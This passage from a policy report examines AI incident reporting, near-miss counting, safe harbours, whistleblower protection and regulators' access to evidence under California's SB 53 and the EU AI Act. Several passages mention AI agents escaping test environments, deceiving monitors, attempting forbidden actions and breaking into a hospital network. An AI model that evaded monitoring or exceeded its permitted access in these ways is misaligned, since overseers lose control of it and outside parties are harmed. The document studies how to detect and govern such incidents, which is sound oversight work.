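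EU rules do not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but limited what they studied. A legal duty to investigate would need a higher threshold than the duty to report, because thorough investigations take weeks and few people are qualified to run them. An agency could reserve investigations for incidents that reach an outside party, involve deception of the monitors, or repeat a failure that the developer claimed to have fixed.

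Better attribution would help victims of an attack learn sooner whose agents were responsible. It would also help investigators inside a company, such as the Hugging Face reviewers, who at first mistook an agent's name for a project phase.

### Near misses and the fear of over-reporting

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They place each event on a path that starts with a hazard, such as a flaw in a system. Exposing the flaw to the outside world creates a situation, which can lead to a near miss or to actual harm, so a rule that covers only harm collects information only at the last step.

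A rule that requires reports only of harm would miss repeated near misses. Suppose agents get out of a test environment 40 times in a year, and a network filter stops 39 of them before they cause harm. Reports of harm would describe one event, which would look like bad luck. Adding near-miss reports would show that the test environment failed 40 times and that only the filter prevented harm in the other 39 cases. If the developer then ran ten times as many agents with the same controls, it should expect about ten harmful escapes a year.

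The usual objection to requiring reports of near misses is that the agency would receive too many to handle. AI agents constantly attempt forbidden actions, and a developer that feared a fine might report every blocked request. Officials would then struggle to find the serious cases, and engineers would spend their time filling in forms. To illustrate with invented figures, if a company blocked 10,000 attempts a month and each report took an hour, it would need more than 60 full-time staff to write them.

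The objection is a good reason not to require a separate report for every attempt, but a rule can treat small events differently. A developer could report separately each event in which an agent got past at least one control, and send only monthly totals for attempts that the first control stopped. The words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" in the federal definition are meant to limit the volume of reports, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. An agency would need to publish worked examples before two developers could be expected to count events the same way.

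### Who reports, and under what name

No single group sees every incident. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) systems captured 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic organisation staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that duplicated reports from other sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In pharmaceuticals, a single system, MedWatch, has different forms for different people.

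For AI, the same approach would mean collecting reports from developers, their employees, outside testers, cloud companies, business customers and victims. The Gemini case involved an outside laboratory, which may have held evidence that Google did not. Dixon and Frase (2024) favour a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. As Wei and Heim describe it, government, industry and non-profits would all use one reporting standard, which would make it possible to match several accounts of the same event.

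An employee who reports a failure may fear the employer more than the regulator. Wei and Heim distinguish open reports, which name the reporter, from confidential reports, which disclose the name only to certain people, and anonymous reports, which disclose it to nobody. Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones because investigators can ask the reporter follow-up questions. Anonymity offers stronger protection in principle, but the employer may still work out who reported a failure if only five people worked on the test.

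SB 53 gives employees some protection. Large developers must give staff who assess or manage risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. Kodama and Chen explain that these staff may also go to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and that the law forbids retaliation if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. All California-based employees are protected if they report a suspected violation of the law. This last protection does little for employees who report an incident below the threshold, because the company can legally leave it unreported.

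Hiding a company's identity is also harder in AI than in older industries, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A few details about the model or the victim would often be enough to identify the company, whereas a report that "one airline" had a near miss could refer to many airlines.

### Learning and punishment

Reporting systems can help an industry learn from failures or hold a company responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People volunteer information more readily when it won't lead to a fine, but a regulator that never fines anyone has little power over a careless company. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both aims could require separate systems.

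California and New York have mandatory reporting systems backed by penalties, while the NIST and NSA centres offer a voluntary one. In principle the two could work together, with developers required to report serious harm to a state regulator and free to share smaller failures with a federal centre that can't punish them. But the states require too little for the mandatory systems to work, and the voluntary one depends on companies trusting federal officials not to pass their reports to someone who can sue. National Law Review already advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations to preserve legal privilege.

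The California lawsuit will affect that trust. Bonta sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, over an incident that state officials had placed below the SB 53 threshold. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and said it had responded transparently. Other developers might conclude that publishing a detailed account invites a lawsuit, or equally that publishing too little does, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details.

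Staying below a reporting threshold does not protect a company from liability. This weakens the argument that broader reporting would create legal risk for developers, because they already face that risk. Broader reporting would still give plaintiffs more evidence to use.

### What a safe harbour should protect

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its appointment system. If the protection were narrow, the hospital could sue for the damage and use the computer logs as evidence, but not the developer's own report. If it were broad, the developer would owe the hospital nothing as long as it had filed the report.

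The broad version would let a careless company avoid paying for its mistakes by filing a report. The narrow version removes most of a company's reason to keep quiet and leaves the victim's claim intact, though a plaintiff would lose the developer's analysis and might have to pay an expert to reconstruct it. The narrow version should probably apply only if the developer reports on time, preserves the logs and does not knowingly mislead the agency. SB 53 already contains a small protection of this kind, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

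It is uncertain whether any of these measures would produce franker reports, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. An agency could run one for a year and compare the number of reports, the delay between detection and reporting, and the share of incidents that outsiders revealed first. If victims and journalists still uncovered most incidents, the protection would have had little effect.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a financial incentive. Developers would pay a deposit before joining the scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A company that had many incidents in a year could still recover the full deposit by reporting them properly.

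### Reports as a guide for attackers

Incident reports can help attackers, especially in the first days after an incident, when other companies may have the same fault and no fix exists. A collection of such reports would also be an attractive target for spies.

Existing rules mainly keep incident reports confidential. California and New York exempt them from public records laws, and the federal practices recommend sharing details with the public only where appropriate, but as early as feasible. Sharing lessons with competitors is harder, because a company that receives a report about a rival's monitor learns how to repair its own but also where the rival is weak.

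An agency can reduce the risk by releasing information in the order people need it. The victim and any company with the same fault would get the technical details at once. The public would first get the dates, the kind of control that failed and the number of outsiders affected, then the method after the repair. In the Australian case, a message on the day of detection could have said only that an agent had entered the portal, and when. That would have given an attacker almost no information, and the government would have had about 30 more days to examine its systems.

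## Giving regulators access to confidential evidence

Besides incident reports, developers send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they send the EU's AI Office their reasons for releasing each model. Government institutes test some models before public release. Prosecutors, courts and legislatures can demand documents that a company would not share voluntarily.

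Each kind of access rests on a different power and answers a different question about a release decision:

| Access | Officials' power | What they see | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filing | A law or code obliges the company to send documents | The company's own account | What the company claimed, and when |
| Government testing | Usually the company's consent | The model or its safeguards | What one version could do |
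| Compelled disclosure | An investigation, subpoena, lawsuit or parliamentary inquiry | Internal messages, drafts and sign-offs | Who knew what, and why they went ahead |

### What companies file in California

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of how using its frontier models internally could lead to catastrophe. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

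The law, as AGORA reproduces it, does not specify what a summary must contain, so a two-page summary might comply as well as a 50-page one. The Cal OES page where companies find the filing portal repeats the statute's sentence without listing required contents. The law also gives the office no express power to ask for the full assessment.

The word "any" leaves another gap, because a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. SB 53 separately requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework. So how much a company files depends largely on what it promised in its framework. A company that promises to assess every new internal model will have more to report than one that promises a yearly review.

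These filings could still help officials judge a release. Suppose a company starts using a model internally in August, files a summary in September and releases the model in November. Officials would read about the model two months before its system card appeared. If the summary described a weakness in monitoring that was missing from the card, they would know to ask whether the company had fixed it. They would not learn why the chief executive approved the release, since the summary covers only internal use.

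SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether public or not, so the ban presumably covers these filings. But an official who has only the summary would have trouble spotting a false statement in it.

Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether a lawmaker who asked for one would get it.

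### How the summaries became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to post on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. Companies could have redacted passages if they described and justified the cuts.

Under the July bill, if releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasoning for the release decision, how it reached that decision and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. It would also have had to state how much access outside testers had before release, and whether it restricted what they could tell the public or government officials. The final law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, the extent of outsiders' involvement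 and the other steps taken under the framework.

By September, lawmakers had changed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They replaced publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

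The legislature gave a different reason in the law itself, because California's constitution requires it to justify limits on public access to official documents. It found that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model might get past its monitors, but a weak one for withholding the date of a filing or the name of the company that made it. The law does not appear to stop Cal OES from publishing a list of those dates and names.

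Some trade groups objected even to confidential filing. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told the committee that quarterly summaries were unnecessary, and warned that the state would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. The second objection is reasonable, since one office would hold information about the unreleased models of several competing companies. Anthropic supported the bill and counted the confidential summaries among its benefits.

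Officials can usually see fuller evidence when it is kept confidential, because a company can show them what it could not safely publish. In California, however, officials gained only a summary, even though the public lost the right to a redacted assessment. Officials would have learned more if Cal OES had received the full assessment, but the office would also have become a more valuable target for spies.

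### The annual reports from 2027

The public will learn a little from two annual reports due from 1 January 2027. Cal OES must report anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both annual reports go to the legislature and the governor, and neither has to cover the internal-use summaries.

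The first Cal OES report could be nearly empty. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so the report could count zero incidents even if there had been dozens of escapes from test environments. The office could make the total easier to interpret by also publishing how many reports it received from companies and the public, and how many of those it judged too minor to count.

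The Department of Technology must also recommend by the same date whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what goes into the Cal OES report.

### What the EU can demand

Officials in Brussels see more of the release decision. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts a new model on the European market. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead. It may redact only what national security law requires. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim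 version that includes its reasons for releasing the model.

This is the closest any routine filing comes to a decision record, but it is still the company's own account. A company could describe its decision accurately without mentioning that a senior researcher objected.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert about a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

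A developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

According to the Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that don't sign the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Meta is one company that declined to sign. The prospect of more requests gives developers a practical reason to join, since signing lets them submit a standard report instead of answering a series of individual demands.

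The AI Office's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an early test of the Commission's powers. The office could use Article 91 to request the transcripts, the root-cause analysis and the dates on which staff first saw signs of the escape. OpenAI might argue that the act's exclusion of research models applies. Whether the office can obtain records about such a model matters for other cases too, because companies increasingly use their most capable models internally first.

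Outsiders may learn little about the evidence even if the investigation succeeds. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and lets them request only data that is strictly necessary. The Commission could announce that a company broke the rules while withholding most of the documents that proved it.

### Testing by government institutes

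Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), produce evidence that the developer did not write. Both depend on developers' cooperation to get non-public versions of models and filters.

A government test can show that a particular version of a model had a dangerous ability or a weakness, but not that the weakness affected the decision to release it. The test also doesn't cover safeguards that the company changes afterwards, as OpenAI did after AISI tested GPT-5.5.

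How much a test shows also depends on time and access. According to Kodama and Chen, where the risk calls for it, the EU's code expects evaluators to have resources that include the model's written reasoning, a version with few safeguards, earlier test results and enough computing power. The code recommends at least 20 business days for testing before release. METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. A government institute could truthfully announce that it found nothing serious after five days with a heavily guarded version, but that would mean much less than the same result after a month with an unguarded one.

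The federal pre-release reviews of models in 2026 are harder to interpret because it is unclear what would have counted as a failure. Congress has set no standard that a frontier model must meet. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from California's governor, a political opponent of the administration, describes Washington's approach as largely voluntary. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October deal with incidents, so they don't set a standard for passing a pre-release review. The White House accord doesn't settle what result should stop a release either.

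A statement that federal testers reviewed a model shows only that they had some access, unless it also specifies the version tested, the time allowed, the tests used and the result that would have led the testers to object. Readers also need to know what would have happened if the testers had objected. If the company could have released the model anyway, the review was only advisory, much like a recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

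Publishing the exact questions in a biological weapons test would let a developer train its model to fail them, and might also help an attacker. CAISI could keep such details secret and still publish the general standard. For example, it could say that it would object if a model helped untrained people complete most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Readers would then know what a favourable review had ruled out, without seeing any of the questions.

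### Compelled disclosure

An authority with the power to compel disclosure can obtain the emails, drafts and dissents behind a company's account of events. Officials usually have no other way to find out whether a chief executive read a warning before approving a release, or whether staff lowered a threshold after seeing a bad result.

Governments might be able to compel companies to hand over evidence when a request fails. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and did not get them, but its lawsuit lets it seek documents through the courts.

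California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the attorney general redacted copies of companies' safety records and let him request unredacted ones. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The attorney general can still investigate under other state laws and seek evidence in a lawsuit, such as the one he brought against OpenAI in November. The five-year rule on keeping unredacted text should help him in such a lawsuit.

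A committee of Congress, a state legislature or a parliament can also compel executives to appear and hand over papers, within the limits of its own rules. It doesn't need to allege that anyone broke the law, so it can examine a decision that was legal but unwise. Its hearings are often public, so the evidence may reach people outside government. But hearings also encourage members to ask dramatic questions, and a committee with few technical staff may not know which documents to request. The list of data that METR examined at Anthropic would be a good starting point.

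Compelling a company to hand over documents is slow and usually happens after something has gone wrong, when the company may already have replaced the model. Its lawyers can contest each demand and claim legal privilege. Investigators also choose documents related to the suspected failure, so they may learn little about the decisions the company got right. Compulsion is therefore a poor way to check every release. However, the possibility that someone will later read their records gives managers a reason either to record their decisions honestly or to record less. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law also requires them to keep particular records.

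### Staff who report concerns

Officials can't ask for a document if they don't know it exists. Employees can tell them about it, so protecting those employees helps officials get evidence, as well as being a matter of fairness.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", the staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It bans developers from retaliating against them or using a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to stop them reporting to the authorities.

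The law also makes a retaliation case easier to win. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. Judges can temporarily stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff from speaking up.

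Suppose a company's framework promises a test for biological weapons risk before every release, and an engineer discovers that managers skipped it. Because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, the engineer can report the missing test to the attorney general without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The law's protection for such reports also covers Californian staff outside the safety team.

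If the company ran the test but designed it badly, it has broken no promise, so the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the bad design created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. That is much harder to show, even though a bad test may mislead the public more than a missing one. The trade groups, on the other side of the debate, made the related argument that the wording is subjective and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk.

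Critics think the protection is too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. The clearest loss was coverage for contractors, which the July bill had included. According to the committee's September analysis, outside red-teamers and auditors no longer qualify. They may see the evidence behind a release, and they depend on the company for their next contract.

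The list of people a covered employee may report to is also short, and it excludes journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. The special protection might therefore not help the two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

The EU's AI Office runs an online tool for reports from staff. Kodama and Chen explain that since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation. Companies that signed the code also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks with reasonable grounds to believe it. Staff outside the EU may find that promise harder to enforce than staff within it.

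### How far to rely on confidential access

There is a strong case for giving regulators confidential access to evidence that would do harm if published. Companies can show officials how a monitor works, where it fails and what an unreleased model can do, without revealing it to attackers or competitors. Officials who receive evidence from several companies can also notice that two of them have the same fault, which neither company could see from its own evidence. Officials can also act on what they read, which members of the public usually cannot do.

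But these benefits depend on officials having enough evidence and expertise to disagree with a company. METR found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research relied heavily on private evidence that the company had only summarised. A Cal OES official with only a summary would be in a weaker position than METR was.

Checking every summary properly would take roughly 360 working days a year, or fewer than two full-time experts. This assumes that five large developers each file four summaries a year, and that each of the 20 checks takes 18 working days, the combined time that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent on site. The real figure would be higher, because this estimate leaves out preparation and writing, but even five times as many people would be a small team for a state government. The office may find it harder to recruit and keep these experts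 than to pay them, because the companies want to hire them too.

The public also can't see how officials judge what they receive. SB 53 does not define how much risk from internal use is too much. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. So if Cal OES reads a worrying summary and does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the office found the risk acceptable, lacked the power to act or failed to understand the document. A company's statement that it has "shared its assessment with the state" does not show that the state agreed with the assessment.

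Cal OES could reduce this problem at little risk by reporting how many summaries it received, how many experts it employed to read them, how many summaries prompted further questions and how many companies answered those questions. These figures would show whether anyone was checking the summaries, though not whether a particular model was safe.

### From trusting to verifying

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the resulting law as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. This flexibility relies on trusting the companies, and the law provides much less for verification.

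In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to generate that evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

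Singer and colleagues also say that a few early choices will shape how California manages risk for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how incident information is sorted. Sorting matters because anyone can submit a report through the Cal OES portal. The office must review every incident report from a developer, but it can choose which reports from the public to read. It might put reports of imminent danger first, then reports of failures that a company claimed to have fixed, then reports that contradict a company's earlier filing. Staff could check the sorting by reading a random sample of the reports they had set aside and counting the serious ones.

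Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. The report discloses that one member of its writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and that a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to look closely at any recommendation that would suit the companies, though the call for stronger checks does not obviously suit them.

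California may go further. In September 2026 the governor signed laws that set up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, private bodies with the expertise to review models for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In the order, he then asked for advice on changing the law again. One idea was to have these organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the proposals were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

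In November, the state's advisers proposed that California, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that licensed verifiers turn those standards into tests and run them throughout a model's development. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would no longer depend on the company's own summary, and outsiders could at least read the standards that the verifiers applied.

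The proposals would also let the state order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Cal OES would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. An official with that power would need reliable evidence within hours, which a quarterly summary can't provide. The proposals aren't binding until the legislature passes them.
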